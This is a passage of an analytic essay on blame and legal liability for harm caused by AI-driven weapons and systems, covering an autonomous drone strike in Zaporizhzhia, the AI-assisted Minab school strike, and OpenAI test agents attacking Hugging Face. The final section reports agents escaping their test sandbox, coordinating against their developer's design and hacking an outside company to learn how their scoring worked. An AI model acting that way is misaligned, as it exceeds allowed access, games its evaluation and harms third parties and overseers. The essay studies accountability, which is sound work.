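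The operators' aim is harder to establish. They may have wanted to cut the Ukrainian army's fuel supply, or to make life in the city frightening and miserable. Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning of the strike, according to UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026). Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that they had sent AI-driven V2U drones against stations in Kharkiv in May. Three days after the deadly strike, another attack on a Zaporizhzhia station killed one person, according to Kostenko's *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). These attacks fit either aim, but the more they concentrate on places where civilians gather, the less plausible the fuel-supply explanation becomes.

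Whether the deaths were a means also depends on the strike's unknown purpose. They did nothing to help destroy propane tanks. But if the purpose was to frighten people, deaths would serve it very well, and the doctrine would condemn the strike no matter how precisely the drone flew.

Even on the most charitable reading of the operators' motives, the strike's likely harm seems to outweigh its likely benefit. Petrol stations sell propane mostly to drivers of civilian cars, and army trucks mostly run on diesel, so the military gain would have been small. The drone was supposed to blow up tanks of inflammable gas beside an apartment building, and it might have killed more people than it did if it had flown perfectly.

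### Intending propane tanks and intending people

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true, but it isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since it would be just as true of a gunner who aims at a propane tank and hits a wall. It also matters less than what the category contains.

If the target category contains only things, any people who get hurt are not intended victims. In many countries' criminal law, intention can transfer from one person to another, so a man who shoots at his brother and kills a stranger is still a murderer, but it can't transfer from a tank to a person. If the category contains people, the operator intends to kill whoever turns out to belong to it. A man who poisons a bottle of wine and leaves it on a park bench intends to kill whoever drinks it, though he doesn't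 know who that will be. The unit near Bakhmut likewise intended to kill the soldiers its drones found. Developers typically train such software on broad categories that may include "person" as well as "military truck", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Someone who launches a drone to hunt for "person" can't excuse himself by saying he had nobody particular in mind.

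A category can also be too broad to show whether an attack is lawful. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes telling an AI-driven drone to fly in a certain direction until its camera picks up the first warehouse. The operator intends to hit a warehouse but doesn't know whether it stores shells or flour, and the software probably can't determine this either.

Double effect helps with all these cases as long as the operator expected some harm. The doctrine separates the expected effects that a person intends from those he merely accepts. If the operator never considered that the drone might crash into an apartment building, the deaths belong to neither group, and the doctrine cannot assess them. Worse, harm he did not think of is not weighed against the good effects, so a thoughtless operator passes the doctrine's test more easily than a thoughtful one. We could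 fix this by counting the harm that a careful operator would have expected. That seems sensible, but it is a rule against negligence and has to come from outside the doctrine.

The operators in this case can hardly have been so innocent. Ukrainian defenders brought down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia that day, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Anyone who sends drones into a city so heavily defended knows that many will come down away from their targets, but not which ones or where. Whoever loaded the terrain images presumably also had pictures of the buildings along the route.

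### Accepting costs to protect civilians

The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought double effect was too permissive, because it lets soldiers kill many civilians so long as they are aiming at something else. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm to civilians and must accept risks to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew low to bomb more accurately, which made them much easier to shoot down.

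A drone has no crew, so an army can usually meet Walzer's demand with less risk to its soldiers. The operators could have chosen an approach that avoided apartment buildings, or attacked when fewer people were about. Programmers could make the drone ditch on empty ground if its software recognised people near the target. This would waste some drones and missions but rarely endanger soldiers. Adding a radio link so that an operator could call off the attack would be riskier, since an enemy can jam the link or use it to locate the operator. Walzer would probably still expect an army to accept some of that risk when it attacks targets in a city.

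Some of these precautions also protect against accidents nobody has foreseen. Flying the drone in over empty ground protects people whether it fails because of a software error, a gust of wind or a bullet. An operator can therefore make a particular harm less likely without foreseeing it, which makes Walzer's demand more useful than double effect alone for judging delegation to machines.

Having a person in control doesn't guarantee such care. Danielle Bell, head of the UN's human rights mission in Ukraine, has pointed out that the operators of short-range drones see their targets in real time (UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights spokesperson Thameen Al-Kheetan and Danielle Bell*). An operator can use that live picture to spare civilians or to hunt them. Her mission counted 111 people killed by short-range drones in front-line areas in July 2026, out of at least 437 civilians killed in Ukraine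 that month, according to Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026). The three who died at the petrol station were less than 1% of the month's total.

### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong target. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes their main example, in which a sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against an invader. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do as a reason not to do it. He follows orders, keeps to the rules about civilians and kills scores of enemy soldiers. Purves and his colleagues think that people must make life-and-death decisions for the right reasons, which the sociopath can't do. They argue that if sending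 him is wrong, so is sending a machine, because a machine can't act for moral reasons either.

They borrow an example to show that the reasons for an act can change what kind of act it is. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful.

Dombrovszki replies that in an army the relevant reasons are those of the commanders, who carry the responsibility, so it is enough that they order an attack with the right intention. The robot's likeness to a sociopath who obeys orders is deliberate, because nobody builds a military robot to have motives of its own. The reply seems right about the choice of the petrol station, which people made for reasons we can judge if we ever learn them. The sociopath example is also weaker than it seems, because part of what disturbs us is surely the suspicion that he will behave badly when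 nobody is watching, even though the example stipulates that he won't. And if every soldier had to act for the right reasons, armies could not use conscripts who fight only because they are afraid of prison.

This reply is limited, because a commander's reasons are general and don't cover every case the machine will encounter. The unit near Bakhmut had a good reason to kill Russian soldiers there, but it did not extend to a wounded man or one with his hands up. A machine set to destroy everything would not have made an exception, whereas a human soldier might have noticed that the reason no longer applied. Better software could perhaps recognise surrender, or the army could use such weapons only against targets that don't surrender, such as radars. The objection is therefore stronger against a drone that targets people than against one that targets propane tanks.

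Purves and his colleagues worried that their argument would also rule out driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to endanger. They answered that cars have a peaceful purpose and would face such choices only rarely, while weapons would face them constantly. Dombrovszki objects that only accidental civilian deaths should count, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, and that the difference is then slight. But this assumes what is in dispute, because Purves and his colleagues think that even a legitimate target must die for the right reasons. Dombrovszki also expected autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones and so pose little danger to civilians, but the attack on Zaporizhzhia went against that expectation.

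### Judging by results

If the machine has no reasons and the operators keep theirs secret, judging the strike only by its results has some appeal. The result for the families is the same whatever the operators intended, and this approach counts harm whether or not anyone foresaw it.

Someone who judges an attack by its expected results still needs a lot of foresight. Suppose an enemy can jam piloted drones, so that 100 launches destroy only 50 targets and kill 4 bystanders, while 100 autonomous drones destroy 90 targets and kill 6 bystanders. The piloted drones kill fewer people per launch, but the army would need 180 launches to destroy 90 targets, which would kill about 7 people. The autonomous drones are therefore slightly safer for the same number of targets, but they would be clearly more dangerous if they really killed 10 people per 100 launches. An army that doesn't know the true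 figure can't tell which weapon to choose. Russia's system was experimental, so its commanders can't have had very reliable figures, but they could have collected some on a test range before sending it to a city.

Judging an act by its actual results requires no foresight, but it can't guide operators, who have to decide before they know the results. On this view, the launch was bad because three people died, and it would have been much less bad if the drone had cleared the roof and burst a tank with nobody around. A defender of the view might say that actual results determine which acts are right, and that operators should follow rules of thumb in practice. But whoever chooses those rules can only choose them by their likely results.

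The Bakhmut test shows how generous the view can be. If Kokhanovskyy is right that the test killed only soldiers, its results were much better than those in Zaporizhzhia. Yet the unit ordered its drones to destroy everything in an area it could not watch, and relied on no medic or villager being there.

### Intent and knowledge in the criminal court

In criminal law, by contrast, the operators' state of mind is central. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in 2025, so the court can try crimes committed on Ukrainian territory. Under Article 30 of the court's statute, judges can normally convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means the person meant to cause it or was aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges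 took that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

Recklessness is therefore not enough under the court's general rule. An operator who thought there was a 5% chance that his drone would kill bystanders took a serious risk but was nowhere near certain. Other courts have been stricter. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, commander of the forces besieging Sarajevo, in 2003, it held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. Ukrainian law also treats a killing as intentional if the killer foresaw it and consciously allowed it to happen without wanting it. This could matter a great deal because, as Irtafax reported, the Ukrainian authorities opened a case on the day of the strike for a violation of the laws of war combined with intentional killing.

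A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court might not need to prove that anyone intended the deaths. Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. If the petrol station was not a military target and the operators knew the facts that made it civilian, they committed this crime by launching the drone at it, even though it missed. In March 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants on this charge for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. A conviction for attacking the station would not be a conviction for killing, but judges could take the deaths into account at sentencing. The harder problem would be identifying and arresting the operators.

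### Commanders and precautions

Article 28, the court's version of command responsibility, can hold a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime that the commander merely should have known about and did nothing about. That standard is close to negligence and easier to meet than Article 30's. But somebody under the commander must have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. Article 28 may therefore apply to the officers above the operators if the operators are guilty of attacking a civilian station, but not if the operators foresaw nothing and had a lawful target.

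Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, doubts that officers will often know enough for courts to convict them. He imagines an autonomous weapon supporting soldiers in Sana'a, Yemen. It fires a rocket at a house because similar houses hid snipers in an earlier war, and it kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the area would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper. Scherer argues that to know enough, an officer would have to understand both how this type of weapon learns and what this particular one had learned in earlier battles.

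His argument is strong for weapons that keep learning in the field, but Homeland Security Newswire noted that the drones in Zaporizhzhia did not. Their commanders could therefore learn about the drones' faults from earlier flights. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. By July the Russian commanders had two months of results, which would have shown them, if they had looked, how often the drones came down in the wrong place.

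Commanders and planners also have duties that apply whether or not a crime takes place. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires them to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that it will cause excessive harm. The operators could check the station before launch but had no way to cancel afterwards. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or two, while people have more time to walk into the path of a slow drone. This is a good reason not to use such a drone in a city if a more controllable weapon is available.

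Article 57 requires feasible precautions and a judgement about expected harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further than this, writing that the law requires people to be able to predict and explain a weapon's choices fully in advance, but nobody can fully predict where every shell will land either.

### Does existing law reach far enough?

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt, in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, argued that existing law is adequate. A person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and command responsibility extends to that person's superiors. A human still decides to launch the weapon and must first take the required precautions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this argument fails once an operator loses contact with the drone. People can then be liable only for what they did before the launch, and they never saw the object that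 the drone would attack. He expects that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching will seldom face prosecution.

Schmitt's argument about the Zaporizhzhia strike is stronger than Castellanos-Jankiewicz's. The operators' most important decision was to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and they made it before they lost contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that investigators can't find out what a drone in a jammed area was targeting. In this case they could at least read what its software had been trained to attack, though they may not be able to if Russia starts encrypting its drones. His most sweeping claim is that the soldier who makes a deliberate choice is an "obsolete legal fiction". If that were true, it is hard to see who would obey the new treaty he wants.

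Schmitt's argument better suits a case in which an army attacks a real fuel depot, takes every feasible precaution and still kills three people in a way nobody could have expected. He could rightly say that nobody should go to prison for this, any more than for a stray shell. But the families would still have lost someone, which is why Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants obligations for states and liability for companies, neither of which has to depend on what an individual intended.

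Holding companies liable would have achieved little in Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia makes the computer for civilian use, doesn't sell it in Russia and says it can't trace every device that others resell. Bondar says the Molniya drone began as a "garage"-level project by civilian engineers and volunteers before the state took it up, so there may be no company behind it with money and a reputation to lose.

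States already have obligations of this kind. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and Article 91 of the Protocol adds a duty to pay compensation for violations. Proving that Russia breached Article 57 would require showing only that its forces failed to take feasible precautions, not that an operator wanted anyone to die. It is harder to find a court that can make Russia pay. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, so the victims' relatives can't bring a case over this strike to the European Court of Human Rights. They can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created in 2023, but the Register only records claims and doesn't pay them.

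## The 2026 Minab school strike: harm that was foreseeable but not foreseen

American missiles killed well over a hundred people in Minab, a city in southern Iran, by hitting the building that planners had chosen, whereas the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed people because it missed its target. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. A Tomahawk flies to a place that people select, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But planners had used AI software to prepare targets so fast that people had little time to check them, and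 those who approved this one apparently believed that the school was a military site.

Sources differ on the death toll. UN investigators counted at least 156 dead, most of them children, according to YAC News. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), relaying Iran's Press TV, reports that 123 of the 168 were children aged 7 to 12. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, Airwars, a research group that records civilian deaths by name and age, puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

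### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the compound, according to Military Times. Images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack, The New Indian Express reports, and the school had its own website.

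In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded some of these changes in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s, and people still have to type in much of its contents. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the system.

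When talks with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, which US forces then struck within 24 hours. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school as a target. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation say that confidence in its classification as a military site stayed high throughout.

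Five reviews are a strong safeguard only if the reviewers work independently. If each then had a 20% chance of missing the error, the chance that all five would miss it would be 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the first reviewer trusts an old record and the other four trust the first, which looks much closer to what happened at Minab, the chance is still 20%.

The Pentagon had a more independent check in its teams for reducing civilian harm, which helped draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools (Michigan Public, 2026). These teams started by looking for civilians, so they were more likely to find a school than someone confirming a military target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by about 90%. The team at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site.

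### What Maven did

The planners used the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends weapons for each target. Military Times reports that the system also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

Humans kept the final decision about what to attack, and no public evidence shows that the software chose the school. The false entry was also much older than the campaign. But Maven clearly sped up the preparation of target lists. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of this work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation.

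The investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and the staff cuts among the causes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. The software may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users relied on a check it did not perform. In that case, the important question is who let them believe the software performed it, which is not publicly known. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and the feature has reportedly already found some. As with Uber's later changes to its cars, this suggests that the check was possible before the strike.

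Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had given Maven outdated data. They are right that only people can deserve the blame here, but the contrast is a little misleading, since trusting software too much is also a human mistake.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Those who approved the target can say they did not know it was a school, but this excuses them only if they are not to blame for their ignorance. Philosophers call blameworthy ignorance *culpable*.

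Holly Smith, who coined the term "benighting act", gives the example of a doctor who treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. A recent issue of his medical journal warned of this danger, but he had not read it. His ignorance is culpable if he could have found out, it was his job to do so, and he had no good excuse for failing to.

The planners could have found out that the site was a school. The school was active on social media, and checking an ordinary online map might have been enough to raise doubts. It was also the planners' job to find out. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the US military must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, and says that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". American doctrine includes an optional process, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder notes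 that it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

Lack of time is the most plausible excuse. It may partly excuse the planners, but it moves the blame to the people who set the schedule and the staffing. A planner with a few minutes per target could not have researched each building. However, the US chose when to start the campaign and how many targets to hit on the first day, and the buildings would still have been there a week later. Even with the deadline, 50 people could have done 1,000 one-hour checks in two and a half working days. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

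Zimmerman and Rosen's regress argument is harder to satisfy, because it requires that somebody knowingly did wrong at some point. *The New Arab's US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals (2026)* relays evidence that somebody may have. Three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency". If this is true, some officials knew they were skipping a necessary check, even though they didn't know what it would have revealed. They would then resemble a version of Smith's doctor who saw a safety warning on the cover of his journal and threw it away, rather than one who forgot about it.

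### Did Maven have a record worth trusting?

People can often reasonably rely on a tool even when they cannot check its results. Doctors trust blood tests, for example, because somebody has measured how often the tests are wrong. There is little public evidence of how often Maven is wrong.

Some evidence comes from Somalia, where the US introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. This version searched drone video for people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compared alleged US strikes there in the two years before and after the system arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts used to derive the last row.

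| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

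Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. The study also has no comparison group, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role.

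The study therefore doesn't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous. It counts against the claim that Maven made them much safer, although the looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Detecting more targets also doesn't establish who they are. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home.

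The military could do a much better study if it recorded when it used the software. But Airwars (2026) reports that when it asked about a student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in 2024, a spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether AI played a part in specific strikes. Without that information, the military can't measure how much its software helps or harms civilians. The staff who trusted Maven to catch old intelligence could hardly have relied on a measured record of success, because the company that built Maven says this was not its task.

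### Knowledge that nobody put together

The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but not that anyone would attack it. The planners of the 2026 US attack did not know about the change. It is possible that nobody knew both facts, and anyone who did would presumably have stopped the strike.

The analyst is hard to blame. The note went into the wrong system, but the analyst may reasonably have expected others to pass it on. An inquiry that blamed only the analyst would make them a moral crumple zone. The people who later reviewed the building without correcting its entry seem more blameworthy than the analyst, if they saw the playground.

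The best candidates for accountability are probably officials who knew that the information was scattered, even if they had never heard of Minab. At least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. If only one entry in 1,000 were a civilian building wrongly listed as military, an army that struck 1,000 entries without further checks would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one such building. If the figure were one in 200, the chance would be above 99%. Nobody knows the true figure, but an official who knew how old the data was could foresee that a large and hurried campaign would probably hit some civilian site, though not which one.

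Each person may still have fallen only a little short, and perhaps none deserves much blame. The British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people, because it had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The captain had no indicator light on the bridge and assumed the doors were shut unless told otherwise, much as the reviewers in 2026 assumed the database was right. Captains had asked the company for indicator lights, but managers had dismissed the idea. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed because the law required a guilty senior individual, and the judge would not combine the failings of several people.

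An American court had already taken a different approach in 1987, when it upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if different employees each know part of the relevant facts, the bank knows them all. Otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its staff ignorant of each other's work.

The court's worry is reasonable, but adding up knowledge in this way credits the organisation with a thought that nobody had. By this method, the US military "knew" in 2026 that it was about to bomb a school, which makes the strike sound like deliberate murder. It seems more accurate to ask what a competently run organisation would have known. Britain moved towards this approach in 2007 with a law under which an organisation can be convicted of manslaughter if the way its senior managers ran it was a gross breach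 of its duty of care. The law exempts combat operations, but the idea behind it fits Minab. On this view, the military's main fault was that it kept knowledge in separate places, despite having been warned about the system, and then planned a campaign that depended on that knowledge being combined.

### Negligent or reckless?

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, reported in September 2026 that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the naval base. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the panel considered the failure to update and verify the intelligence worse than negligence. In its view, the US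 knew there was a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly.

The weak point is whether anyone was aware of the risk. If everyone who reviewed the target was sure it was military, nobody consciously ignored a risk, and the failure looks like negligence, however gross. CNN's sources would support the panel, because officials who override alerts about old data know there is a risk. A court would then have to decide whether knowing that some targets on a long list may be wrong is enough, or whether the official must have doubted this one. Amnesty International drew a similar line soon after the strike, saying that failing to identify the school would indicate gross negligence, while knowing that a school stood beside the compound and attacking without all feasible precautions would be reckless.

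The panel also reported that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is somewhat at odds with Pentagon officials' accounts, which focus on an old entry for a naval facility. If the panel is right, planners had a particular reason to look closely at this building shortly before the attack, which makes it harder to excuse them for missing the signs that it was a school.

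"Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the panel's report is not legally binding. Even if a court accepted the finding, recklessness would not normally satisfy the mental element that the International Criminal Court requires.

### Who has answered

The Trump administration first suggested that Iranian forces had hit the school. Weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In June, Trump said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. After the UN panel reported, a White House spokeswoman said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The US has not directly accepted responsibility.

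The Pentagon's investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, but Congress had still not received it more than four months after the strike, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so what the public knows about them comes from anonymous officials. There is no public report that the US has disciplined or prosecuted anyone. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in Washington after the strike that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. The public does not yet know which commander that would be. Lawfare argues that the inquiry should also examine whether Hegseth's dismantling of civilian protection helped make the attack possible, which would extend the inquiry well above the level of a field commander.

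In November a court in Tehran heard the families' claim for damages against the US government, Trump and Israeli leaders, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The defendants did not appear, and the judge has not yet given a verdict. Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the US and four European countries. These will face serious obstacles, because American law bars most claims against the government over combat or over injuries abroad, and European courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

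Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the US is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. Doing so would probably also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the same UN panel accused them of crimes against humanity for killing protesters.

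## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: what must a developer foresee?

Nobody at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose the target that its AI agents attacked in July 2026, whereas American planners did choose the building in Minab, though they were wrong about what it was. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than usual, and it intended the agents running on those models to stay inside an isolated test environment. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

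METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The test required each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

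Many agents had already found the hidden strings by a shortcut, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to reject answers reached that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

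The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI says it neither instructed the agents to act this way nor foresaw that they would.

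### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disagrees about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. On November 16, 2026, he filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI and the foundation linked to it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

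International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims against the company. California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which is roughly something that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

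Bonta also says that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A developer can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone, so the 80 may include many cases in which an agent did no damage.

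The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 between them. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading advertisement as a separate violation, which can produce far larger sums. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

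OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. OpenAI could reply that the other labs identified it only after July. No court has ruled on these questions.

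### How broadly to describe the harm

Foreseeability matters to both of California's claims, although neither is an ordinary negligence claim. It is harder to call a risk unreasonable, or a safety assurance misleading, if the company had no way of knowing about the danger. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

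Someone who suffered a loss from such an attack could sue for negligence, though Hugging Face has indicated that it will not take legal action. Under California's general rule, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. That bill became law, and a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets the defendant present evidence about foreseeability, so a developer could argue that nobody could have known its agents would attack.

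In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, not the exact way it came about. Judges then have to decide what counts as a kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the judges held that the workers should have foreseen burns, and the boy won. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided soon afterwards, a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten liquid. An unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The judges thought a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, and the man lost. He would presumably have won if they had described the harm as burns from hot liquid.

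A court could likewise choose how broadly to describe the OpenAI incident. Described broadly, a software test went wrong and damaged someone else's computers. Any developer can foresee that, because software tests often go wrong. Described narrowly, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face over a July weekend to learn about a check that the scoring program didn't make. Hardly anyone could have predicted this. A description between the two is that agents being tested for their hacking ability got out and hacked an outside company to try to improve their scores. A careful developer would probably have expected that this could happen, because the agents were good at finding security flaws, had fewer safeguards than usual and faced some tasks that they could not solve.

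So OpenAI loses the argument about foreseeability under the first description, wins it under the second and probably loses it under the third. Even if OpenAI lost that argument, a court would still have to find its precautions inadequate before it could hold OpenAI liable.

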